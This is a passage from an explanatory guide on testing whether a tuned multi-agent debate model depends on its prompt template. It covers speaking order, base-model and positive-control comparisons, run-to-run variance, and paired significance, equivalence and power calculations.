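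Later debate rounds may have little effect because agents have little left to say. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Their prompts described one as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. Ji scored each second-round argument by how much its meaning differed from the first-round text, where zero is no difference. The median was 0.068, so a typical second-round argument mostly repeated what the agents had already written. A few scored far higher, and a low median doesn't rule out an occasional useful correction.

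### Who speaks first

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested how much speaking order matters when agents take turns, as the company's agents do under its new rules.

Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, and debated for four rounds before a majority vote. The strong model spoke either before both weak ones or after both. The models, the questions and the rest of the protocol were the same in both orders. The experiment covered ten pairings of models and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

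The researchers also measured the strong model's influence, which is the share of debates that ended with the answer that model gave when working alone. They counted only debates in which the strong and weak models had given different answers alone and the final answer was one of those two.

| | Strong model last | Strong model first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 58.83% | 79.84% |
| Accuracy of the debate | 66.43% | 68.78% |

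Moving the strong model to the front raised its influence by 21 points but accuracy by only about 2.3, though that gain is slightly larger than the company's whole drop. As with identity labels, a large shift in how agents treat each other's answers can have a modest effect on the score.

The company's agents are copies of one model, so none is stronger than the others and should go first for that reason. Order can still matter if the copies have different instructions. Ji ran the panel in all six orders, and accuracy varied by 1.6 to 8.0 points, depending on the benchmark. Panels tended to find claims unsupported when the skeptic went first and supported when the advocate did. Chance probably explains part of the spread, because repeated runs of an unchanged panel on 120 claims differed by about 3.3 points. If the company's agents differ only in name, the shuffling recommended earlier should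 average out any effect of order.

Speaking order is also easy to confuse with the order in which answers appear in the prompt. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that rearranged answers agents had already written independently. Answers placed later had more influence in that experiment, whereas the first speaker had the advantage in Xu and colleagues' own. Rearranging finished answers changes only the prompt's layout, while changing who speaks first also changes what the later speakers write.

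### Who sees what, and how the debate ends

Restricting what agents can read has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. On WiCE, a benchmark of claims to check against evidence, Ji's panel scored 83.6% when agents could see the full history of the previous round and 78.8% when they could not. On StrategyQA, however, Kaesberg and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points when they stopped agents from discussing the question and showed them only the solutions from the previous turn. Having every agent draft its own answer before reading the others' raised accuracy by 3.3 points over the usual procedure. The team noticed that agents often only refined the first answer they saw, and thinks the restrictions helped by keeping the answers more diverse.

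The rule for ending a debate can matter even more. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four ways of voting with three consensus rules, under which the debate continues until enough agents agree on one solution. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, voting averaged 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. Consensus did better on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark, with 36.0% against 31.1%. One voting rule let agents approve any number of solutions. They approved so many that 59% of debates ended without a decision, and the team left that rule out of the voting averages.

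The researchers meant to change only the decision rule, but the length of the debates changed too. Agents could not vote until after the third turn, while a consensus could form earlier. Debates averaged 3.38 rounds with voting and 1.42 with consensus. The extra discussion could therefore explain some of the difference in accuracy, although the StrategyQA results for different numbers of rounds suggest that more discussion wouldn't always help.

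Adding a judge would be an even larger change for the company, because the result would then depend on the judge's ability as well as the agents'. The closest comparison in these experiments comes from *Debate or Vote*, where a central agent combined the other agents' answers after each round. That arrangement had the lowest average accuracy with both models.

### Matching the budget and the information

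If one version of a debate lets the agents write more, the tester should check whether the extra text explains the result. The company's old structure produces six responses per question, from three agents in two rounds, and the new one produces nine. At 300 tokens per response (a token is a word or part of a word), the total rises from 1,800 tokens per question to 2,700.

Limiting each response to 200 tokens in the new version would equalise the totals, but it might cut off answers before the agents finish them. The company would do better to test turn-taking and the third round separately. It can test turn-taking by keeping two rounds in both versions, so that each produces six responses. It can test the third round by comparing a normal third round with one in which each agent rereads only its own answer. Both versions then produce nine responses, but the agents hear from each other a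 second time only in the normal one.

Both versions should also have the same response-length limit and stopping rule. If debates can stop early, the company should record how many rounds each one used. It should also count the tokens the agents write, since agents with the same limit may write different amounts.

The company can check the information by listing what each agent reads before giving its second answer.

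| Agent | Speaking at the same time | Speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob's first answer, Carol's first answer | Bob's first answer, Carol's first answer |
| Bob | Alice's first answer, Carol's first answer | Alice's second answer, Carol's first answer |
| Carol | Alice's first answer, Bob's first answer | Alice's second answer, Bob's second answer |

Each agent reads two answers in both versions if the program replaces Alice's first answer with her second. If the program keeps the old answer when it adds a new one, Carol reads four answers and the comparison is no longer fair.

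The table also shows that Alice reads the same things in both versions, so she can serve as a check. If the company reuses the saved first-round answers, her second answers should be equally accurate in both, apart from chance. If her accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, something else has changed, such as a stray heading or an instruction about taking turns.

When the agents speak in turn, Bob and Carol read an answer that Alice has already revised in light of the other agents' answers, so they still read different text in the two versions. Closer matching can't remove this difference because it is inherent in speaking in turn. To find out whether the difference matters more after debate training, the company would have to test the base model on the same two versions.

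### Changing names and structure separately

The company ran two versions of its test, one with the old persona names and debate structure and one with new names and a new structure. A two-by-two design adds the two mixed versions, old names with the new structure and new names with the old structure. Here are invented results for all four versions on the same 500 questions. The new structure includes both the third round and turn-taking, as in the original test.

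| | Old names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Old structure | 80.0% (400 correct) | 82.0% (410 correct) |
| New structure | 76.0% (380 correct) | 78.0% (390 correct) |

The new names raise accuracy by 2 points under either structure, and the new structure lowers it by 4 points with either set of names. The company saw only the combined result, a drop from 80.0% to 78.0%, which looked harmless. It would have missed that the new structure led to 20 fewer correct answers, a drop that deserves an explanation.

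The four results also show whether the effect of the names depends on the structure. Write $y$ for accuracy, with the names as the first subscript and the structure as the second. The interaction is the effect of the new names under the new structure, minus their effect under the old one:

$$I = (y_{\text{new,new}} - y_{\text{old,new}}) - (y_{\text{new,old}} - y_{\text{old,old}})$$

In the table above, this is (78 − 76) − (82 − 80) = 0, so the two effects simply add up. But the same first and last results could also come from a very different pattern:

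| | Old names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Old structure | 80.0% (400 correct) | 78.0% (390 correct) |
| New structure | 78.0% (390 correct) | 78.0% (390 correct) |

Now either change alone lowers the score by 2 points, and so do both together. The interaction is (78 − 78) − (78 − 80) = 2. A model would produce this pattern if the exact training template gave it a small boost that any change removed. That would be a mild form of template memorisation, which the first table shows no sign of. But differences of ten questions can easily arise by chance, so the company would need more questions or repeated runs to tell the two patterns apart.

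Published experiments often leave out some combinations of prompt and debate structure. Xu and colleagues found that when the strong model spoke last, a prompt describing it as less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 points and accuracy by 1.64 points. They did not try the prompt when the strong model spoke first. Doing so would help show whether the description helps in any position or only makes up for speaking last.

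The company should test all four versions on the same questions with the same answer parser, using several sets of new names. The agents answer separately in the first round under both structures, so the company can generate those answers once for each set of names and use them in both. This removes one source of random variation from the comparison of structures.

If the new structure does cause a 4-point drop, the company still has to separate the effect of the third round from that of the turn-taking, and neither effect would necessarily be evidence of dependence on the template. For a more direct test, it could keep the debate's rules and make layout the second factor. The four versions would combine old or new names with old or new headings and delimiters, and every version would give the agents the same information and number of turns.

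## Choosing models and runs to compare with

Suppose the company keeps its debate rules and changes only the layout of the prompt, and its tuned model loses 2 points. That loss is hard to interpret on its own, because the model may have memorised its training template, the new layout may be harder for any model, or the second run may have scored lower by chance. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), which measures memorisation in models that write code, raises another possibility, that the model never learned enough about the underlying problem to handle a variant of it.

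Five comparisons help to separate these explanations.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The tuned model with the same prompt, run again | How much the score varies by chance |
| The base model with both prompts | Whether the new prompt is harder even without the training |
| A model deliberately overfitted to one template | Whether the test can detect the fault |
| A model trained on many templates | Whether more varied training prevents the loss |
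| The tuned model with no debate | Whether the loss occurs before agents read each other's answers |

### Running the same prompt again

An agent's score varies even when nobody changes the prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on 500 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. Each model ran ten times with every combination of two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so the company could see a two-point drop without changing anything.

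Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that runs a model can still produce tiny numerical differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run ended with a patch that broke the code, and the second solved the task. Small differences can also grow in a debate, because each agent reads what the others wrote.

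Temperature can also change the average score. In these experiments, the model DeepSWE solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. The company should therefore use its normal temperature for every run in the test.

Results tend to vary less between runs on shorter tasks. *MemCode* (2026) reports scores from 77.86% to 78.70% over six runs at temperature zero on 1,540 questions about long conversations. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that each required a correctly written call to a software tool. Over ten runs at temperature zero, only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever changed between right and wrong.

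Chen and colleagues also tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as putting labels around the request. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 2 points across the four versions, but the wording did affect which tasks Gemini 3.5 Flash got right. The standard deviations they report for that model imply that two runs of the same prompt disagreed on about 1% of tasks, while two versions of the prompt disagreed on about 3% to 4%.

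A judge adds its own variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, three complete runs of GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Rerunning only the judge three times on saved transcripts gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If the company adds a judge to its debates, it should rerun the judge separately.

Chance differences between runs can look like a meaningful effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that ranks the rare diseases a patient might have. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. All the agents they removed normally work after the ranking is finished, so removing them could not affect the ranking. The share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 points, because the ranking agent also ran again. A reader who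 didn't know this might conclude that the agent that writes the explanations had been making the diagnoses worse.

The company can check how much accuracy varies by chance by generating the first-round answers afresh for the two-round and three-round versions. A third round of debate cannot affect those answers, so any difference in first-round accuracy is due to chance. The company should also run each version several times and compare the averages. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with the variation typical of their experiments, reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of each version.

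### Testing the base model

Repeated runs can establish that the tuned model really does worse with the new prompt, but they cannot show that training is responsible. For that, the company needs to test the base model with both prompts and calculate the difference in differences:

$$D = (y_{\text{tuned,old}} - y_{\text{tuned,new}}) - (y_{\text{base,old}} - y_{\text{base,new}})$$

Here $y$ is accuracy, and the subscripts give the model and the prompt. $D$ is the tuned model's loss minus the base model's loss. The table shows two invented results for the base model.

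| | Old prompt | New prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Base model, result A | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Base model, result B | 62% | 62% | 0 points |

With result A, $D$ is 2 − 2 = 0. The new prompt lowers both models' performance by the same amount, so there is no sign that training made the model more dependent on the old prompt. With result B, $D$ is 2 − 0 = 2. Performance drops only after training, as it would with mild template memorisation.

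Training added 18 points with the old prompt. With the new prompt, it adds 18 points in result A and 16 in result B, so even in the less favourable case, most of what the model learned does not depend on the template.

Because $D$ combines four scores, it varies more than any one of them. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the score from a single run typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each of the four scores comes from one run with that standard deviation, and the runs are independent, $D$ has a standard deviation of 3 points, so a value of 2 could easily occur by chance.

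The base model also needs to score high enough for a drop to be visible. The small Qwen model scored 0.5% on GPQA before MACA training, so no prompt could have lowered its score by 2 points. A base model that cannot follow the debate format at all would be equally uninformative.

#### An example from software repair

Bjarnason and colleagues' data can be used to calculate $D$, although their study was not about template memorisation. DeepSWE is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers tuned in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. Bjarnason's team also tested it in nano-agent, a simple scaffold that they wrote and that no model had seen in training. The table gives averages over ten runs at each model's recommended temperature.

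| Model | R2E-Gym | nano-agent | Loss in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 31.4% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B, its base model | 23.9% | 16.4% | 7.5 points |
| Devstral 2, an unrelated model | 34.9% | 63.5% | −28.6 points |

DeepSWE lost 3.0 points in the unfamiliar scaffold, but its base model lost 7.5, so DeepSWE's loss doesn't show that it depends on its training scaffold. $D$ is 3.0 − 7.5 = −4.5, which means that training helped more in the unfamiliar scaffold. The two models have different recommended temperatures, but $D$ is also negative, at −7.1, when both run at temperature zero.

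The scaffolds provide different tools, so switching between them changes how the agent works as well as its prompt. DeepSWE might still depend on details of R2E-Gym's wording that this comparison cannot isolate.

The company has to compare its tuned model with the model it started training from. If it used an unrelated model instead, it could get almost any value of $D$. Devstral 2, for example, did much better in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym.

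### Overfitting a model on purpose

If $D$ is close to zero, the company should check whether its test could have detected a problem. One way is to create a model that has the problem, known as a positive control, and give it the same test.

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, created a suitable pair of models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and saved one version after three passes through the data and another after ten. The second version had memorised much more and gave far lower probability to the reference solutions for new problems, although many of those problems have several valid solutions.

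This problem was not visible in ordinary accuracy, since the overtrained model scored 76.4% on GSM8K and the normal one scored 75.6%. The team then added harmless opening lines to the prompts, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together."

| | No added line | Average with an added line | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrained model | 76.4% | 72.4% | 4.0 points |
| Normal model | 75.6% | 74.1% | 1.5 points |

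The overtrained model lost 2.5 points more than the normal one. The extra loss was similar for all four opening lines, from 1.9 to 2.8 points. So even severe overtraining may cause a difference no larger than the one the company is trying to interpret. A test with 500 questions and one run of each prompt could easily miss a difference that small.

Memorising solutions is different from depending on a template, so the company could make a closer match to its problem by training a copy of its model to answer correctly when the debaters have numbers and incorrectly when they have other names. It could train several such copies, with the fault affecting a different share of the questions in each. If the test detects a fault that affects 10% of questions but misses one that affects 3%, then finding no fault in the real model rules out only faults that affect 10% of questions or more.

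### Training a model on many templates

The company can also train a copy of its base model on the same debates for the same number of steps, but vary the persona names and layout across examples. It can then test both tuned models on a layout that neither saw in training. If the model trained on one template loses accuracy and the other does not, the uniform training prompt is a likely cause. Varied prompts helped in this way in the Sokoban experiments described earlier.

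*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with agents that act in simple text worlds. The models are old and small, but the experiment is still useful because it covers several of the comparisons in the table above.

The team calls the problem prompt overfitting. Suppose a model learns a way of choosing actions, $\pi$, from prompts in format $P_i$. It has overfitted if the set of formats $P$ contains some other format $P_j$ for which

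$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P_j] < \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P_i]$$

by a significant margin, where $R$ is the reward. The definition assumes that every format preserves the information the agent needs, so that an ideal agent could earn the same reward with any of them. One bad format is enough to establish overfitting, while good results on a few formats cannot rule it out for the rest. The definition does not involve the base model, so it could also apply when a format is simply harder for every model.

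Each prompt told the agent its goal, its possible actions, what it could see and what it was carrying. The four formats presented this information in different ways:

- **Lines:** each part on a separate line
- **Reordered:** the same parts in another order
- **Tags:** markers at the beginning and end of each part
- **Prose:** all the parts in continuous text

In the text world where the agent tidied a house, the prose version also included an introduction with instructions to put misplaced objects away, so more than the format changed. But the introduction gave the agent more information, so it is unlikely to explain a fall in performance.

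After reinforcement learning with the first format only, Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters succeeded in more than 90% of the household tasks, up from at most 45% before training. But success fell by over 30 points when the prompt changed to prose. Changing the prompt to tags had a similar effect in a second, grid-based world. One agent went back and forth between two actions four times before it returned to the task.

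Larger models lost less, though still far more than 2 points in most cases. These are their success rates on the household tasks after training with the first format:

| Model | Lines | Reordered | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |

Reordering the prompt caused Llama's largest loss and Flan-T5's smallest. A tester who tried only that change would have reached very different conclusions about the two models.

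The results before training help to identify the cause of the dependence on format. The 780-million-parameter model initially averaged 38% on the household tasks and did about equally well with all four formats. After training with one format, it averaged 83%, but its success varied significantly between formats. Training therefore seems to have introduced the dependence. The smallest model's success already varied between formats before training, so its uneven results afterwards are harder to attribute to training.

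Training on all four formats made success rates on the household tasks much more even across formats. It also raised the average from 80% to 88% for the smallest model and from 83% to 87% for the 780-million-parameter model. These models did not quite match the peak performance of models trained on only one format.

#### How the models represented the prompts

The team also examined the internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They measured how closely two representations pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The table shows the averages for the smallest model.

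| Training | Same format, different situations | Same situation, different formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 0.376 |
| One format | 0.991 | 0.382 |
| All four formats | 0.991 | 0.371 |

The model represented different situations almost identically when they shared a format, but it represented the same situation quite differently when the format changed. The two larger models in this part of the study showed the same pattern, with similarities of about 0.46 to 0.55 across formats.

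This clustering was just as strong before training, so training cannot have caused it, although Aissi and colleagues treat it as further evidence of prompt overfitting. It was also just as strong in the model trained on all four formats, which performed evenly across them. If the company found that its tuned model grouped debates by layout, it would have to check whether the base model did the same. Even a difference between the two models would not show that accuracy depends on the layout.

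#### A fifth format and a remedy

Two of the three models trained on all four formats did significantly worse on a fifth, which the team wrote with new section names, a different order and an extra tag for context. The smallest model succeeded 77% of the time on the new format, compared with an average of 88% on the others. The 780-million-parameter model scored 80%, compared with 87%, a difference close to the significance threshold. The third model, GPT-Neo, showed no significant difference.

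To reduce the dependence, Aissi and colleagues added a second objective to training, known as a contrastive loss. It penalises the model when it represents one situation too differently in two formats. For a situation $s$, another situation $s'$, and formats $i$ and $j$, the penalty has the form

$$\max\big(\Delta(z_i^s, z_j^s) - \Delta(z_i^s, z_i^{s'}) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

where $z$ is a representation and $\Delta$ is the squared distance between two of them. The penalty disappears once the two versions of the same situation are closer together than two different situations in the same format, by a margin of at least 1.

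The models still learned to act from the first format only, but the penalty used all four. Similarity across formats rose to between 0.81 and 0.94. Success with the fifth format rose too:

| Model | Trained on all four formats | Trained on one format, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

The penalty did not help everywhere. In the grid world, the 780-million-parameter model averaged 82% with it and 85% without it, and GPT-Neo still did worse with the prose format. But given the household results, the company could also compare its original model with one trained with such a penalty. If the second model keeps its accuracy in new layouts, the original model's loss of accuracy there was probably avoidable.

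### Removing the debate

The company should also have its tuned model answer each question alone. The simplest way is to use the first-round answers. A separate prompt that doesn't mention a debate would introduce another template, and the tuned model might do worse for that reason.

Suppose a single agent's accuracy on first answers falls from 77% to 75% when the layout changes, while the debate score falls from 80% to 78%. The loss then appears before the debate begins, and how the agents handle each other's answers may not contribute to it. If first-answer accuracy stays at 77% but the debate score still falls, the company should look at the later rounds or at the vote.

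In that second case, a two-point loss removes two-thirds of the benefit of the debate and vote, which added 3 points with the old layout and add only 1 with the new one.

Xu and colleagues made a similar check in their experiments on speaking order. They gave individual models the personality prompts from the debates and found that the models' accuracy when working alone was broadly stable. They conclude that changes in individual accuracy are unlikely to explain the differences they saw in debates.

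That is reasonable for the large changes in influence, but less certain for the small changes in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strong model in half of the pairings, scored 52.60% alone with no personality prompt and 53.48% alone with a prompt that made it less agreeable. This 0.88-point gain is more than half the 1.64-point gain in debates where the strong model spoke last. The company should therefore subtract any change in accuracy that the prompt causes without debate before it attributes the rest to the debate.

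### Testing several changes

All five comparisons can still mislead if the company chooses an easy change to the prompt. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers tested agents in Alfworld, a text simulation of household tasks, where the prompt lists the commands an agent can use. They reworded these commands in four ways and adjusted the simulation to match.

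Two of the agents, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, were trained on Alfworld. The researchers' own agent, also called AgentRefine, was trained on other tasks. The table shows the percentage of 134 tasks that each agent completed.

| Change | Untuned Llama 3 8B | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "with" becomes "using" in commands to clean, cool or heat something | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
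| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| The space between an object's name and number disappears | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

Agent-FLAN lost 45.6 points when one preposition changed, while the untuned model gained 0.7, so the difference in differences is 46.3 points. For the other three changes, the difference in differences is 18.0, 35.1 and 10.5 points. The smallest figure is for the missing space, and a tester who tried only that change would have found less than a quarter of the dependence that changing the preposition exposed.

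The average share of each task that Agent-FLAN completed fell much less with the new preposition, from 79.7% to 58.8%. This suggests that it could still do much of the work but failed at particular steps, perhaps because it kept using the old command.

An Alfworld agent should fail if it ignores the new commands, but a debater can ignore its new name and still answer the question. The company would get a more demanding test by changing something the agent must act on, such as the required format for the final answer, and updating the parser to accept only the new format.

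#### Reading the averages

*AgentRefine* gives Agent-FLAN an average of 36.9% across its "perturbations", but two of the six scores in that average do not come from changed prompts. One is the original score of 67.2%. The other, listed as a fifth perturbation, is the 1.5% the model scored after the researchers retrained it without the Alfworld data. That score shows how much the agent had relied on Alfworld examples but not how it responds to new wording.

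The four real changes average 38.2%, which is close to the published figure only because the very high and very low scores largely cancel out. Together they raise the standard deviation, which falls from about 22 points to about 14 when both are removed.

The untuned model in the table is also an imperfect baseline. Fu and colleagues say they trained from the base version of Llama 3, but the untuned scores are for the Instruct version, which had already been trained to follow instructions. This mismatch matters little for a 46-point difference, but it could matter a great deal for a 2-point one.

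Chance is also unlikely to explain the largest losses. When Fu and colleagues ran the three tuned agents ten times at a temperature of 1, the agents' success rates in Alfworld had standard deviations of 2.6 to 3.9 points.

However, a large loss does not always mean that an agent memorised the template. The researchers also trained a smaller version of AgentRefine on only 4,000 examples, none from Alfworld. Removing the spaces cut its success rate from 36.6% to 13.4%, a larger loss than Agent-FLAN's. This version could not have memorised Alfworld's prompts from that training, so it must have been sensitive to the missing spaces for another reason.

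#### A second test with the same changes

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the test with the same changes, but it is not an independent check of the earlier results. Its figures for AgentGym, Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine are identical to those in *AgentRefine*, so Xia and colleagues probably copied them. The averages in *AgentRM* include the retraining condition and the original score.

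Their new result comes from a system that does not tune the acting model. The model attempts each task five times, and a separately trained reward model chooses the best attempt. The system completed 54.5% of tasks with the original commands, and 54.5%, 53.0%, 48.5% and 49.3% with the four changes.

The two largest losses, 6.0 and 5.2 points, came from changes that each lowered untuned Llama's score by 4.5 points. The difference in differences is therefore only 1.5 and 0.7 points in those cases, and at most 3.7 points across all four changes. Most of the system's sensitivity to the new wording could come from the untuned model that takes the actions.

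The company should choose several layouts before it sees any results, test its tuned and base models on all of them, and report the difference between the two models on each layout as well as the average. If the difference is near zero on four layouts and 10 points on a fifth, the average is only about 2 points, even though the tuned model has a serious problem with the fifth.

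## Measuring a small change in accuracy

The company's drop from 80.0% to 78.0% on 500 questions could mean that 40 right answers turned wrong and 30 wrong answers turned right, or that 12 turned wrong and 2 turned right. The second case is stronger evidence of a real drop in accuracy, because a larger share of the changed answers turned wrong.

### Counting the answers that changed

A discordant item is a question that the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under the other. Only these items show which prompt works better. The table gives the two possible results.

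| | 40/30 result | 12/2 result |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both templates | 360 | 388 |
| Right with the old, wrong with the new | 40 | 12 |
| Wrong with the old, right with the new | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong with both templates | 70 | 98 |
| Change in accuracy | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

To find the uncertainty, score each question −1 if its answer turned wrong, +1 if it turned right and 0 if neither happened. The average of these scores is the change in accuracy. If $b$ answers turned wrong and $c$ turned right out of $n$, the change and its standard error are

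$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}}$$

For the 40/30 result, $d$ is −10/500, or −0.020. The share of discordant items is 70/500, or 0.14, so the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.14 - 0.0004)/500}$, about 0.0167. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.3 points, either way, from −5.3 to +1.3 points.

For the 12/2 result, the share of discordant items is only 0.028 and the standard error is 0.0074. The interval runs from −3.5 to −0.5 points, so it excludes zero.

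*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis whenever two sets of answers cover the same questions. An unpaired analysis uses only the two accuracies, so it gives the same interval for both results, from about −7.0 to +3.0 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard question tends to be hard with either template, and its difficulty cancels out.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to calculate a p-value. If the template makes no difference, a discordant item is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version, as *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives it, is

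$$p = \min\{1,\; 2\Pr[\text{Binom}(b+c, \tfrac{1}{2}) \le \min(b,c)]\}$$

The 12/2 result is like 14 coin tosses with only 2 heads. There are 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, and 106 of them have 2 heads or fewer. Doubling that share, to allow for an imbalance in either direction, gives p = 212/16,384, or about 0.013. For the 40/30 result, p is about 0.28.

Some researchers switch to an approximate test when there are at least 25 discordant items, as in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). For the 40/30 result, the approximate statistic is $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c) = 81/70$, which also gives p ≈ 0.28. The exact test is easy to run on a computer, so the company can use it for any number of items.

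The intervals above are approximations too, and they become less accurate as the test set shrinks. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow.

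If the company had 50 questions and no discordant items, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, even though up to about 6% of all such questions could be discordant. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian interval for small test sets, and Newcombe's interval for paired proportions is another option. For the 12/2 result, Newcombe's limits are within about 0.1 points of the simple formula's, so the choice between them hardly matters with 500 questions.

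### Why "not significant" does not mean "no change"

The 40/30 result is compatible with no change, but its interval also includes a loss of 5 points. If the company reported only that the difference was not significant, readers might conclude that the template didn't matter, when the test was too small to show whether it did.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any change large enough to matter. The tester chooses an equivalence margin, the largest change to treat as negligible. One test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and another checks whether they rule out an equally large gain. If each uses a 5% significance level, the model passes when the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies within the margin.

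| | 90% interval | 5-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/30 result | −4.75 to +0.75 | Passes | Fails |
| 12/2 result | −3.22 to −0.78 | Passes | Fails |

With a 5-point margin, the 12/2 result is statistically significant and also meets the test for equivalence. The new template probably lowers accuracy, but by less than the company had decided would matter.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of stronger evidence of equivalence. This debate experiment compared agents' majority votes on 4,900 questions after a second round in which they either reconsidered their answers alone or read each other's reasoning. Reading the reasoning turned 107 majority answers right and 107 wrong, so accuracy was 77.35% in both conditions. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy was −0.59 to +0.59 points, which is within even a 1-point equivalence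 margin.

### Choosing a margin in advance

The company should write down its margin before it runs the test. If it chooses a 5-point margin after seeing that the 90% interval reaches −4.75, passing means very little.

The company could choose the margin by deciding how much of the training gain it is willing to lose. In the earlier comparison with the base model, training added 18 points with the old prompt. A 5-point margin would treat the loss of more than a quarter of that gain as negligible, while a 3-point margin would allow a loss of up to a sixth.

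Known faults can also help the company choose its margin. The overtrained mathematics model described earlier lost only 2.5 points more than the normal one when the prompt changed. To detect a problem of that size, the company needs a margin below 2.5 points.

A small change in accuracy can also be compared with the differences that people in the field treat as important. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, surveyed 171 results from papers on methods that improve agents by rewriting their prompts, memories or tools. The proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. A company that would advertise a gain of that size can't consistently treat a 4-point loss as negligible.

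A small test set doesn't justify a wide margin. If 500 questions are too few to support a 2-point margin, the company needs more data or a weaker conclusion. If only losses in accuracy matter, it can check only whether the lower end of the interval stays above the negative margin.

### How many questions a two-point change needs

Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. For a paired test, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of questions as

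$$N^\star = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to detect and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the question scores of −1, 0 and +1. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With 14% of items discordant and a 2-point change, the variance is 0.1396 and

$$N^\star = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.1396}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}700$$

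The company has fewer than a fifth of the questions it needs. If 2.8% of questions were discordant, as in the 12/2 result, about 540 questions would be enough.

The same formula also gives the smallest change that a test can reliably detect. For 500 questions with 14% discordant, it is 4.7 points. In a more extreme example from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), 18 of 200 answers changed one way and 17 the other. The difference was half a point, but the test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more.

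A measured loss smaller than this minimum detectable change can still be significant. With 500 questions, 14% of them discordant, a measured loss of 3.3 points would be significant. But if the true loss were 3.3 points, the test would detect it only about half the time.

Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 pairs of models on one public leaderboard had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the size displayed. He also warns that some power calculators are built for unpaired data, and that users who adjust the output for pairing in the obvious way get about half the right number. In his worked example, three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 questions when the correct number was 1,028.

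The company may not know its discordant rate before the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of the paired difference is often close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the variance would be 0.16, and detecting a 2-point change would take about 3,100 questions. This rule comes mainly from comparisons of different models, so comparing two templates on a single model may take fewer. A small pilot would give a better estimate.

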